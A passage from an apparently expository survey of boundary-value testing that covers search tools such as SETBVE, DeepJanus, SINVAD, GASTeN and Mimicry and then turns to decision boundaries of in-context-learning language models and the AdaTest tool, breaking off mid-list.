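AutoBVA doesn't seek out different kinds of pairs during the search, and clustering afterwards can't recover a border the search never reached. *SETBVE* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and colleagues, 2026) sorts pairs during the search instead. Its archive is a grid in which each cell stands for a combination of properties, such as which two classes the outputs belong to, how many of the outputs are errors, and how many digits the inputs have. Each cell keeps only the pair with the highest program derivative found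 so far. A pair with a low derivative can therefore stay in the archive if no better pair with the same properties has been found.

*Automated Exploration and Explanation of Software Boundaries* (Akbarova, 2026) gives an example with a function that reports whether a point lies inside a region. A component called the Sampler draws (10, 15), which is inside, and (10, 1), which is outside. The Explorer then moves the outside point to (10, 9), still outside, which reduces the distance between the points from 14 to 6. The output distance is 1, so the derivative rises from 1/14 (0.07) to 1/6 (0.17), and the new pair replaces the old one in its grid cell. The Tracer then searches the surrounding area for more pairs along the same border. These go straight to the final list because each grid cell holds only one pair.

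In experiments with 30 functions, SETBVE filled up to 90 percentage points more of the grid than AutoBVA did. AutoBVA typically stopped improving after 30 seconds, while SETBVE was still improving after ten minutes. On a date function, AutoBVA's pairs covered about 5% of the cells that any method had reached, while the Sampler alone covered about 80%. So random sampling with a good archive can be enough to produce variety. The Sampler's pairs were looser, though, with derivatives averaging 24% of the best known value for their cell, compared with 96% for AutoBVA's.

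The comparison favours SETBVE because it uses the cells that SETBVE's search is designed to fill. Some of these cells differ only in the number of digits in the inputs, which gives little information about the program's behaviour. For the body mass index program, Akbarova notes that SETBVE found more of the same borders rather than different ones. AutoBVA had found just a handful of pairs between "Normal" and "Overweight", whereas SETBVE traced that border across a wide range of heights and weights. This clearly helps a tester who wants to map the borders, but it is less useful for finding new kinds of error.

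All these searches need a way to change an input slightly. That is easy for a number, but a programmer has to design it separately for text, lists and other types. Akbarova's later tool, ABEX, gives this job to large language models. The models write instructions for making new pairs or altering stored ones, and add more when the archive has a gap. The instructions for making pairs mostly filled empty cells, while those for altering pairs mostly made stored pairs tighter. ABEX also worked on text and lists, but each run used millions of tokens and cost a few dollars.

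### Pushing valid inputs over the edge

A search can also separate the two aims, first spreading the inputs out and then pushing them across the border. *Finding a Boundary between Valid and Invalid Regions of the Input Space* (Marculescu and Feldt, 2018) does this for the border between inputs that a program accepts and those it rejects as errors. The search first generates valid inputs as far as possible from the known valid ones, which drives them towards the edge of the valid region. It then mutates these inputs until they become invalid. This produces two matched sets of tests, one on each side of the border.

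This search needs only a property that switches from true to false, not an output distance, so it would work equally well with hard labels. Marculescu and Feldt were interested in this border because an input that is valid under the specification may be invalid in the finished program. The search would have more trouble finding a pocket of invalid inputs in the middle of the valid region, because its first step leads away from it.

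### Diverse pairs for trained classifiers

In *Automated Boundary Identification for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2024), Dobslaw and Feldt applied the program derivative to trained models. They argue that methods such as adversarial attacks, which start from a known input and look for a small change that changes its classification, explore only the parts of the boundary near existing data. A model is likely to be less certain far from its training data, so where the boundary lies may matter more there. A tester should therefore see a small set of pairs spread along the whole boundary.

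The algorithm picks two classes at random and draws one training example from each. An evolutionary search then moves the two inputs closer together, keeping their classes different, until every feature differs by less than a thousandth of its range.

The algorithm stores a fixed number of pairs, either 10 or 20. For each stored pair, it adds up the distances to the two nearest other pairs. It then swaps a new pair in for the stored pair with the smallest sum, and keeps the swap only if the average sum goes up. As a result, it usually rejects a new pair from a crowded part of the border and accepts one from an empty part.

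Dobslaw and Feldt tested decision trees on seven datasets, with ten runs for each setting. With the diversity rule, the average distance from a pair to its two nearest pairs was 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as without it. For ten pairs on the iris dataset, which is used to classify flowers by four measurements, this distance rose from 2.23 to 5.22. The standard deviation fell from 0.79 to 0.22, so the pairs were also more evenly spaced.

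These figures show that the rule spreads pairs out, but the comparison is uneven. The version without the rule kept the first 10 or 20 pairs it found, while the version with it chose its pairs from 2,000 searches. The score is also almost the same quantity that the rule maximises, so it isn't an independent measure of how much of the border the pairs cover.

The scale of the features is a problem here too. On a census dataset, the average distance with 20 diverse pairs was about 189,000, which must come almost entirely from features with very large values. Pairs can look well spread by this measure even if they all involve people of the same age.

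An evolutionary search also uses many queries to bring two numerical inputs together, whereas halving the distance between them would reach the same tolerance in ten. The tester could combine halving with the same archive rule and use the saved queries to try more starting pairs. Evolution is more useful when an input has no meaningful midpoint or when the search has to balance several aims at once.

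### DeepJanus: editing digits and roads

Images and driving scenes pose both of these problems. The average of two handwritten digits is usually a blur, and random changes to pixels produce noise instead of different handwriting. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, therefore ran their search on an editable description of each input, which their tool, DeepJanus, converts back into an image or a road. (A later alternative is to use an image generator as the source of inputs.)

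DeepJanus describes a digit as a set of smooth curves, which a standard program produces by tracing the outline of a 28 × 28 pixel image. Each curve has a start point, an end point and two control points that bend it. A mutation moves one of these points slightly, and DeepJanus redraws the shape as pixels. Strokes therefore stay smooth, although repeated mutations can still make a digit unreadable.

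DeepJanus describes a road as a list of points along its centre line, joins them with a smooth curve and builds a two-lane road in a driving simulator. It rejects roads that cross themselves, extend outside a fixed square or end where they began. A neural network then steers a car along the road using only images from the car's camera. Because the network outputs a steering angle instead of a class, the border lies between roads on which the car stays in its lane and roads on which it doesn't.

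#### Two fitness functions

Each candidate is a pair of inputs made from the same seed, an input that the system handles correctly. DeepJanus looks for pairs in which the system behaves correctly on one input and wrongly on the other. It scores each pair x, with members m₁ and m₂, in two ways. One function, which the search maximises, rewards a pair for being different from those in the archive and for having similar members:

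f₁(x) = (distance from x to the nearest archived pair) − k · (distance from m₁ to m₂).

The constant k sets the balance between finding pairs far from the archive and finding pairs whose members are close together. For digits, Riccio and Tonella used k = 0.1. A pair that is 6 away from the archive and has members 2 apart scores 6 − 0.2 = 5.8. A tighter pair that is 4.5 away from the archive and has members 0.5 apart scores 4.5 − 0.05 = 4.45. The search favours the wider pair because it comes from a less explored area.

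The other function, which the search minimises, measures how close the pair is to the border:

f₂(x) = e(m₁) · e(m₂) if this product is positive, and −1 otherwise.

For digits, e is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Suppose the original image of a 5 gets 0.90 for "5" and 0.06 for "6", so e = 0.84. An altered copy gets 0.48 for "5" and 0.45 for "6", so e = 0.03. The product of the two e values is about 0.025, so the pair is near the border. Another small mutation might swap the copy's two scores. Then the copy's e would be −0.03 and f₂ would become −1.

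Every pair that straddles the border gets the same −1, so moving a pair further into the wrong class has no benefit. If the network misclassifies both members, the product is positive again and the pair doesn't count. The search needs class scores to approach the border gradually.

For roads, e is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre during the drive. In a lane 4 metres wide, e is 0.5 if that distance is 1.5 metres and −0.2 if it is 2.2 metres.

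A single pair is rarely the best on both functions. DeepJanus uses a common method called NSGA-II, which ranks a candidate highest if every candidate that beats it on one function is worse on the other. Among candidates with the same rank, it selects those in less crowded areas first.

#### The archive and fresh starts

DeepJanus archives only pairs whose two inputs lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary. It adds a new pair if its distance from the nearest archived pair exceeds a set threshold. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of the two pairs has more similar inputs. A lower threshold allows more pairs, closer together, which show the boundary in more detail.

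DeepJanus also regularly replaces some of the worst candidates with new ones generated from seeds that haven't yet produced an archived pair. Such measures were necessary because, in preliminary runs without the reward for being different, the search tended to get stuck on a tiny part of the border.

#### Better and worse models

Riccio and Tonella tested two digit classifiers of the same design. One had an accuracy of 99.11%, and the other, which they deliberately trained badly, had 84.34%. They also tested a steering network trained on 30 varied roads and another trained on a single wavy road.

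DeepJanus treats a mutated 5 as still a 5 and counts any other predicted class as an error, but some altered digits no longer look like a 5. Twenty people therefore judged a sample of the misclassified digits. For roads, the test oracle was a highway design guideline, which required every curve on a valid road to have a radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour.

| System | Valid failures, better model | Valid failures, worse model |
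|---|---|---|
| Digits | 69 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Roads | 1 of 142 | 56 of 229 |

The road results are clearer than the digit results. All but one of the better steering network's failures occurred on roads that violated the guideline, and the exception met it by less than half a foot. The worse network failed on many acceptable roads. For digits, people recognised 77% of the images that the better classifier got wrong, so even a model with 99% accuracy had many readable digits just beyond its decision boundary. But people were less sure of these digits than of the ones the worse classifier got wrong. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average confidence in the digits they recognised correctly was 0.46 for the better model and 1.52 for the worse one.

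Other people compared failures of the better and worse models side by side. In comparisons where both judges agreed, they found the worse model's digit easier to read in 77 of 81 cases and its road easier to drive in 79 of 88. A good model's border therefore tends to lie where the task is hard for people too.

Riccio and Tonella also tried to measure a model's quality with one number, the average distance between its boundary inputs and a simple reference input, such as a straight road. This distance was only 3% to 6% larger for the better models, and for failing roads the difference wasn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Inspecting the inputs themselves was more informative than this average.

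DLFuzz, a tool that changes pixels using the network's gradients, produced noisy images closer to the reference digit. Their average distance from it didn't distinguish the two classifiers. DLFuzz doesn't reward variety within a run, so the difference could come from the archive, the editable curves or both.

### When every query is a simulation

For digits, DeepJanus ran 4,000 generations with a population of 100, or about 400,000 altered images. For roads, it ran 100 generations with a population of 12, or about 1,200 altered roads. Each simulated drive takes far longer than labelling an image. The search space is also larger, because whether a drive ends safely depends on the road, the weather, other traffic and the neural network's output at each moment.

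In 2023, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues published MLCSHE, a method that splits this space in two and searches it by cooperative co-evolution. One population contains driving scenarios, and the other contains possible sequences of outputs from the machine-learning component, such as the car positions it reports. A simulation needs one member of each, so the search scores each member by how close its combinations with members of the other population come to the border between safe and unsafe. Each population has fewer variables than a population of complete simulations would have, and a promising scenario can be reused with many output sequences.

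Two simulations with nearly the same settings can end differently, so MLCSHE treats safety as a probability and places the boundary where the chance of an unsafe outcome reaches a threshold that the tester chooses. If three of ten simulations with similar settings end in a collision, the estimated risk for those settings is 30%. They are well inside the unsafe region if the threshold is 10%, but close to the boundary if it is 25%. Ten simulations give only a rough estimate, and the true risk could be 10% or 60%.

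Sharifi and colleagues compared the methods by how many distinct boundary solutions they found, so that near-copies of one situation couldn't inflate the result. In a case study with a self-driving system, MLCSHE was significantly more effective and efficient than random search and a standard genetic algorithm. Its map describes the conditions under which the component's outputs would endanger the car. Finding out whether a particular trained network ever produces those outputs requires running the network itself.

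A search can also save simulations by using earlier results to predict where failures are likely. Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues did this in 2018 for a vision-based driving system. They ran an evolutionary search for a few generations and then fitted a decision tree to the results. The tree used simple conditions, such as pedestrian speed or weather type, to split the scenarios into regions with many failures and regions with few. They continued the search inside the regions with many failures and refitted the tree as new results came in. Their method found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than the same kind of search without the tree.

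The decision tree is a surrogate model that people can read, and its thresholds roughly map the border. But the search uses the tree to find more failures, whereas DeepJanus, as Riccio and Tonella point out, tries to reach the border without going far beyond it. As with any surrogate, gaps in the early data can mislead the search. For example, if the first simulations contain no failures in fog, the search may run few more simulations in fog.

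## Keeping boundary inputs realistic with generative models

DeepJanus keeps its digits legible by editing curves, which requires a compact, editable description of the input. Nobody has such a description for photographs in general. A tester can still search for the boundary between two photographs by repeated halving, but each midpoint is a pixel-by-pixel average. Between a photograph of a car and one of a truck, every intermediate image shows a faint truck on top of a faint car. If the classifier switches from "car" to "truck" when the mixture is 41% truck, that image is a real point on the model's decision boundary. But no camera will take such a picture, so the point may reveal little about how the model classifies real photographs of vehicles.

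Other changes to pixels have the same problem, because almost every possible image looks like static. Testers therefore want valid inputs, meaning ones that could occur in the intended use and that a person can recognise as belonging to the domain. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) argues that testing should look for realistic situations in which a system fails, and that the search should therefore stay among realistic images from the start.

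### Searching codes instead of pixels

A generative model is a network that learns from example images to produce new, similar ones. It makes each image from a list of numbers called a code, and the space of all codes is called the latent space. In a variational autoencoder, one common type, an encoder E turns an image into a code and a decoder D turns a code back into an image. For 28 × 28 pixel images of digits, Kang and colleagues replaced the 784 pixel values with codes of 400 numbers.

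The latent space gives "between two inputs" a different meaning. For images a and b and a mixing share t from 0 to 1, the two kinds of intermediate image are

(1 − t)·a + t·b in pixels, and
D((1 − t)·E(a) + t·E(b)) in latent space.

Halfway between a 4 and a 9, the pixel formula produces one digit printed over the other, while the latent formula ideally produces a single digit with a partly closed top. The tester runs the classifier on the decoded image, so halving works as before and still needs only hard labels.

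A decoder rarely reproduces an image exactly, so the tester should first check that the classifier still assigns different classes to the decoded versions of a and b. Two nearby codes can also decode to rather different images, so the tolerance δ for a boundary pair should apply to the images, which are the classifier's inputs.

### SINVAD: random changes to a code

Kang and colleagues' tool, SINVAD, looks for the smallest change to an image's code that changes the predicted class. It gives each candidate image i, made from a starting image i₀, the score

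f(i) = ∞ if the class is unchanged, and ‖E(i) − E(i₀)‖ otherwise,

and tries to make this as small as possible. This is the nearest-border problem that HopSkipJump solves, with distance measured between codes.

The evolutionary search adds random numbers to the starting image's code to create a population, combines parts of different codes, and makes further small random changes. It also resets some of the numbers to their original values. If the class still differs after a reset, the candidate scores better because it is closer to the starting image.

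To check that SINVAD's images were near the decision boundary, Kang and colleagues measured the gap between the classifier's two highest class scores. The average gap was 0.06 for SINVAD's digits and 0.996 for ordinary test digits. For small photographs in 1,000 classes, it was 0.04 for SINVAD's images and 0.20 for ordinary test images. Ordinary test images are an easy comparison, though, because a good classifier is confident about most of them.

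The human study is more informative. Kang and colleagues took 100 digits and 100 letters and made three border images from each, one with SINVAD and two with attacks that use the classifier's gradients to alter pixels. Several hundred people rated from 1 to 5 how much each image resembled the two classes on either side of the border. SINVAD's image was the most ambiguous of the three for 55% of the digits and 58% of the letters. Its images were still recognisable, since the two ratings for a SINVAD digit added up to 6.12 on average, compared with 6.24 for a real digit, whereas pure noise would get about 2.

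Kang and colleagues take people's confusion about these images as evidence that the latent space matches human perception. But the confusion also makes the images weaker evidence against the classifier, because if people can't tell whether a digit is a 7 or a 9, either output is defensible.

How often the search succeeds between two particular classes can also reveal a training problem before it clearly affects accuracy. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues swapped some training labels between two classes that the classifier normally kept apart, such as 0 and 1. They then counted how often SINVAD could turn an image of one class into one that the classifier assigned to the other. With up to 10% of the labels mixed, this success rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the amount of mixing, compared with only 0.53 for the error rate on ordinary test digits.

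### GASTeN: a generator trained for one classifier

SINVAD searches the codes of a fixed generator. GASTeN, which Cunha and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead changes the generator so that most of its images fall near the border of a given two-class classifier. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images from random codes while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

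After some ordinary training, GASTeN adds a penalty to the quantity that the generator minimises:

ordinary GAN loss + α · |C(G(z)) − 0.5|.

Here G(z) is the image made from code z, C is the classifier's score for one of its two classes, and α is the weight of the penalty. An image with a score of 0.9 adds 0.4α, and one with a score of 0.5 adds nothing. The first term keeps the images realistic, and the second pulls them towards the border.

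Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, in *GASTeNv2*, changed the network's layers and also tried a penalty based on the squared distance from 0.5. They measured nearness to the border by the average confusion distance, which is the mean of |C(G(z)) − 0.5|. For realism they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. These are their results for three small classifiers that distinguish 5s from 3s:

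| Version | FID | Images with a score between 0.4 and 0.6, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original layers | 5.8 to 11.8 | 1,579 to 2,620 |
| New layers | 20.5 to 24.7 | 4,595 to 6,756 |
| New layers, squared penalty | 26.6 to 32.8 | 5,074 to 6,613 |

The versions that produced more border images had worse FID, partly because of the measures themselves. Most real 5s and 3s are clear, so even a set of perfectly drawn ambiguous digits would differ from them statistically.

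Because σ² is fixed during training, the squared penalty is α(C − 0.5)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Teixeira and colleagues present σ² as an adjustable tolerance around 0.5, but only the ratio α/σ² matters, so halving σ² has the same effect as doubling α.

A trained GASTeN generator can produce any number of border images, but each classifier needs its own generator. Training also requires the classifier's gradients, so GASTeN isn't a black-box method. A tester without access to the gradients would have to train the generator on a surrogate model and then check the images on the real classifier.

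### Mimicry: blending two codes layer by layer

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) introduced Mimicry, which needs the classifier's class scores but not its gradients. It uses StyleGAN, a type of GAN whose codes have several layers. In the version used for small images, the first three layers mainly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour. A tester can therefore give a car some of a truck's shape without changing the car's colour.

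The search for one border image works as follows:

1. Draw a random code for the starting class, say 5, and generate an image from it. If the classifier doesn't output "5", draw again.
2. Take the class with the second-highest score as the target. If the scores are 0.90 for "5" and 0.06 for "6", the target is 6.
3. Draw a code for the target class.
4. Create a population of blends. Each blend has one weight κ per layer, and each layer of the new code is κ times the starting code's layer plus (1 − κ) times the target code's layer.
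5. Generate an image from every blend, query the classifier, and score how evenly balanced the two classes are.
6. Let an evolutionary optimiser produce new weights from the best blends, and return to step 5 until the budget runs out.

If a number in the first layer is 2.0 in the code for the 5 and −1.0 in the code for the 6, a weight of 0.7 on the 5 gives 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × (−1.0) = 1.1. Using a different weight in each layer allows many routes between the two images, whereas a single weight for the whole code would allow only one.

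With p₁ as the score of the starting class and p₂ as the score of the target, the balance is

|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂).

Zero means perfect balance, so the optimiser minimises it. Weißl and colleagues evaluate the final images with a separate measure, the boundary distance. This is the Euclidean distance between the full list of class scores and an ideal list with 0.5 for each of the two classes and 0 for the rest. Three sets of scores show how the measures differ:

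| Score for "5" | Score for "6" | Score for "8" | Balance | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.65/0.95 = 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.02/0.94 = 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0/0.10 = 0 | 1.10 |

The classifier gives the last image equal probabilities of being a "5" and a "6", but classifies it as an "8" with high confidence. Mimicry reduces the risk of such a result by letting the target class change during the search when another class becomes a closer competitor.

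The optimiser's second objective rewards weights that differ from those of the previous population, but different weights do not necessarily produce different images. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, this objective pushed many weights towards 0 or 1, so the corresponding layers each came almost entirely from one of the two codes.

### How Mimicry compared with SINVAD and DeepJanus

Weißl and colleagues tested the same type of classifier on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and ten classes of ImageNet. They allowed each method up to 15,000 queries per border image and sought ten images per class, for a maximum of 1.5 million queries per dataset. They ran DeepJanus on only the first three datasets because its editable curves can't represent the photographs in the other two.

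Mimicry had the lowest boundary distance on all five datasets. The difference was statistically significant in seven of the eight comparisons, the exception being SINVAD on MNIST. The escape ratio, the share of images for which the starting class was no longer among the two highest-scoring classes, favoured Mimicry too:

| Dataset | Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
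| FashionMNIST | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | – |
| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.59 | – |

On ImageNet, then, more than half of SINVAD's images had drifted away from the border that the tester wanted to examine.

The comparison of boundary distances favours Mimicry, because Mimicry directly optimises the balance between two scores, which is nearly what boundary distance measures. SINVAD looks for a small change in the latent code that flips the class, and DeepJanus's objective does not reward balancing the scores once a pair straddles the border. SINVAD also stops early when it makes no progress, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it stopped after the fewest queries its settings allowed.

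Results were mixed for label coverage, which measures how evenly the images spread over the possible target classes. DeepJanus did better on MNIST, and Mimicry's advantage was significant in only three of the eight comparisons. Weißl and colleagues point out that high coverage isn't always desirable, since a 7 may naturally border a 1 but hardly an 8. DeepJanus also scored higher on a measure of how much an image's structure had changed, though the hard black-and-white edges in its images inflate that measure. Mimicry was much slower than SINVAD, taking about 80 seconds per 15,000 queries on the small images, compared with SINVAD's 3 to 5 seconds. On ImageNet, Mimicry took 413 seconds and SINVAD took 8.

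### What people saw in the images

For the human ratings, about 20 people per dataset looked at ten images from each method and selected every class they could recognise. Validity is the share of answers that named any class at all:

| Dataset | Method | Validity | Saw the starting class | Saw the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| | SINVAD | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
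| | DeepJanus | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| FashionMNIST | Mimicry | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | SINVAD | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| | DeepJanus | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| | SINVAD | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| | DeepJanus | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| | SINVAD | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| | SINVAD | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

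Mimicry had the highest validity on the first four datasets and tied with SINVAD on ImageNet. There were only ten images per method, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

A valid image can still show the wrong class. On ImageNet, people recognised some class in 71% of cases, but it was one of the two classes at the intended boundary only 25% of the time. SINVAD did slightly better on this measure, at 31%, because it mostly blurred a real photograph and left the original object visible. DeepJanus was best at preserving the starting class on MNIST and SVHN, which matters to a tester who wants to count misclassifications.

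In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) studied five test generators with 220 human assessors and found the same gap between validity and correct labels. Automated checks accepted 84% of the generated inputs as valid, but the inputs did not always keep their expected label.

Newer generators can produce more convincing images. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) built HyNeA, a tool based on a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. They surveyed 20 people, who said the original class was still present in 79% of their answers about HyNeA's ImageNet images and 29% of those about Mimicry's. The average realism ratings, from 0 to 1, were 0.75 for HyNeA and 0.39 for Mimicry. But HyNeA uses the classifier's gradients and aims for misclassified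 images that keep their label, whereas Mimicry was designed to mix two classes. The survey also used a version of Mimicry with HyNeA's objectives instead of its own. The ratings therefore show how much a better generator and gradients can help, but not which method is better at finding borders.

### Cheaper searches and more typical images

Fifteen thousand queries is a lot for one border image. Once a tester has two codes that decode to different classes, repeatedly halving the range of a single mixing weight locates a change of class in about ten queries. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, a follow-up to Mimicry, uses this method but mixes only selected layers of the two codes. Each search finds one crossing, so a tester who wants variety has to start from many pairs of codes.

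The follow-up also tried to make the images more realistic by pulling each code w towards the generator's average code w̄ before the search:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

With ψ = 1 the code stays where it is, and with ψ = 0.6 it keeps 60% of its distance from the average. Two people judged 25 border images per setting. Lowering ψ from 1 to 0.6 raised the number of valid images from 11 to 20 on MNIST and from 13 to 17 on CIFAR-10. The valid images also became more alike, with their average perceptual distance from each other falling from 0.194 to 0.152 on MNIST and from 0.424 to 0.383 on CIFAR-10. Pulling codes inwards makes the images more typical but leaves out the parts of the border where only unusual images lie.

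Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) present a tool called LATTE in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*. LATTE picks a real image of another class, moves the starting image's code part of the way towards that image's code, and queries the classifier once, then repeats this with thousands of other images. It saves time because it doesn't search for the border. With the same number of generated images, LATTE found 9% to 29% more changed predictions than Mimicry on six classifiers and took about a quarter of the time. Its images also stayed closer to the starting images, as measured by a separate vision network.

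These changed predictions aren't necessarily errors. LATTE moves up to halfway towards an image of another class, and the experiments included no human check of what the resulting images showed. LATTE also doesn't measure how far past the border an image is, but its results could serve as starting points for halving.

### Equal scores and distance from the border

Mimicry treats an image as close to the border when two class scores are nearly equal. But its distance from the border in input space also depends on how steeply the scores change. Suppose two credit models switch from "accept" to "refuse" at a debt of £12,050, and a tester tries £12,000. The score for "accept" is 0.993 in the first model, where scores change steeply around the limit, and 0.512 in the second, where they change gradually. The input is £50 from the border in both models, yet Mimicry's boundary distance is 0.70 for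 the first and 0.02 for the second.

Low boundary distances can therefore result from a classifier's scores changing gradually, so they are a poor basis for comparing two models. A tester can avoid the problem by repeatedly halving the gap between the balanced image and an image of a different class, then reporting the distance between the final two images. The halving also works for classifiers that return only hard labels, for which Mimicry can't compute its balance.

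### Parts of the border that the generator cannot reach

All these methods need a generator for the right kind of input. Weißl and colleagues trained theirs on the classifier's own training data or used existing ones for the same datasets. A bank that buys a model from a secretive supplier may have neither the training data nor a suitable generator. Mimicry also needs a generator that can produce a chosen class. When they applied it to a classifier of facial attributes, such as glasses or a smile, there were no such target classes, and Mimicry changed the prediction for only 1% of the faces.

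Even with a good generator, the search finds only part of the decision boundary, because codes of 400 numbers can describe only a small fraction of the possible arrangements of 784 pixels. This restriction is intended when the inputs must be realistic, but it makes the resulting map of the boundary unsuitable for security, because an attacker can send unrealistic images.

The slice can also leave out realistic inputs. Kang and colleagues warn that if a dataset contains few faces from an ethnic group, the generator will rarely produce them. A classifier trained on the same data may be least reliable on those faces, so the search is likely to miss the part of the border where testing is most needed.

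A tester can look for such gaps by encoding and decoding real images that the generator didn't see in training. When Kang and colleagues did this with unusual digits, autoencoders with very short codes turned a 7 into a 3, a 9 or a 4. For small photographs in ten classes, a classifier was right on 67.4% of the originals, 59.5% of the copies from an advanced autoencoder and 32.6% of the copies from a simple one. Real images that come back altered beyond recognition lie outside what the generator can represent, so the tester has to search near them in other ways, such as repeatedly halving the distance between real photographs or making small changes to their pixels.

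## Finding boundaries in language models and conversational agents

Two sentences can't be averaged the way two photographs can, even if the averaged photograph would look unrealistic. A tester can change "the soup was cold" into "the staff were lovely" one word at a time, but an intermediate sentence such as "the staff were cold" has its own meaning rather than one between the two.

Closeness is also hard to define for text. Inserting "not" is a small edit, but it can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a sentiment classifier should often change its output. Other small edits should not change the output. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes a commercial classifier that labelled "I really liked this place" as positive and "I really like this place" as neutral, although the sentences differ by one letter and a reader would give them the same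 label.

A language model can help by rewriting text fluently. *LIME-LLM* (2026), a method for explaining the predictions of text classifiers, masks some words in a text, preferably those that matter most to the prediction. A language model then fills the gaps, either to keep the predicted class or to push the text towards another one. When the aim is to change the class, the instructions forbid synonyms of the important words. *LIME-LLM* then fits a surrogate model to the results. The rewritten texts are readable, but the method does not ensure that those on opposite sides of the decision boundary are close together.

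Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same input can get different replies. A tester can repeat each query and take the majority, but this is slow and not fully reliable. If a support agent refuses a request in 70% of runs, the majority of five runs is "refuse" only about 84% of the time. Plain bisection can't recover from a wrong answer.

The replies are also free text instead of class names. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) treats each token (a word or part of one) as a choice from all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and derives a decision boundary for whole replies from these choices. It concludes that computing this boundary directly is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible replies of 20 tokens. Testers therefore sort replies into a few classes, such as "cancelled the booking" and "did not cancel it". They often use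 another language model for the sorting, and its mistakes can make a boundary appear where there is none.

### Classifiers made from a prompt

Some of these problems disappear when a language model is used as an ordinary classifier. With in-context learning, the prompt lists labelled examples followed by a new input, and the model answers with a label. If the inputs are pairs of numbers, the tester can compute midpoints and distances between them and plot the decision boundary.

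In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) mapped these boundaries for models ranging from a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o. They queried every point on a 50 × 50 grid, so each map took 2,500 queries. Even when a straight line could separate the examples, the models' regions were fragmented, whereas a support vector machine produced a smooth boundary. More in-context examples improved accuracy but did not smooth the models' boundaries.

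The boundaries also depended on details that shouldn't matter. Shuffling the same 32 examples or renaming the labels moved one Llama model's boundary. Storing another model's weights with 4 bits instead of 8 flipped its output where it was least certain. A boundary map therefore holds only for the exact combination of model, prompt and numerical precision that was tested.

Zhao and colleagues also used uncertainty sampling to choose grid points, which they added to the prompt with correct labels from a well-trained classifier. This produced a smoother decision boundary than adding randomly chosen examples. But each added example creates a new classifier, so the method improves the boundary instead of mapping a fixed one.

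These findings describe models from 2024 and earlier. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, on 20 tasks with two features. Each prompt contained 60 labelled points. The model labelled a grid of 400 points, 100 at a time and in ten different orders, and each point was assigned its majority label. They then gave the same examples to 252 classical classifiers. A Gaussian process agreed with the language model most often, on 91.6% of the grid, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest example, agreed on 91.0%. The classifiers that best matched another model, Qwen3-235B, also used distances between points. For real texts, *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) likewise found slightly more agreement with nearest-neighbour classification.

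An agreement of 91.6% means that the labels differed at about 34 of the 400 points, and most of these were near borders. A straight border across the grid has only 40 points directly beside it, so the figure is better evidence for the broad regions than for exactly where they end. The maps also aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because a majority vote hides variation between runs, and a model that labels 100 points in one reply may be more consistent than one that labels them separately.

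The resemblance to classical methods disappeared on larger tables with more features, where no classical classifier agreed with the language model on more than 64.8% of predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki trained these classifiers on the examples in the prompt, not on the language model's answers, so a surrogate fitted to the answers might agree more often. They also used random projections to vary the number of columns in each dataset. Adding columns lowered the language model's accuracy, while the accuracy of eight classical methods stayed the same or improved. With about 16 or more columns, the language model did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class.

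Asking the model for its rule might let a tester skip the queries. Garnelo and Czarnecki tried this on the 20 tasks with two features. In six, both the predictions and the stated rule fitted the data. In four, the predictions mostly fitted but the stated rule didn't, so the rule didn't match the model's actual boundary. In the other ten, neither fitted.

### AdaTest: a person filters the suggestions

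For ordinary sentences, Ribeiro and Lundberg built AdaTest, in which a language model suggests inputs and a person decides which are valid. Each test combines a text with an expectation, for example that a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. The search repeats four steps:

1. Put about seven existing tests on a topic into a prompt, usually with those that fail or come closest to failing near the end, where they have the most influence.
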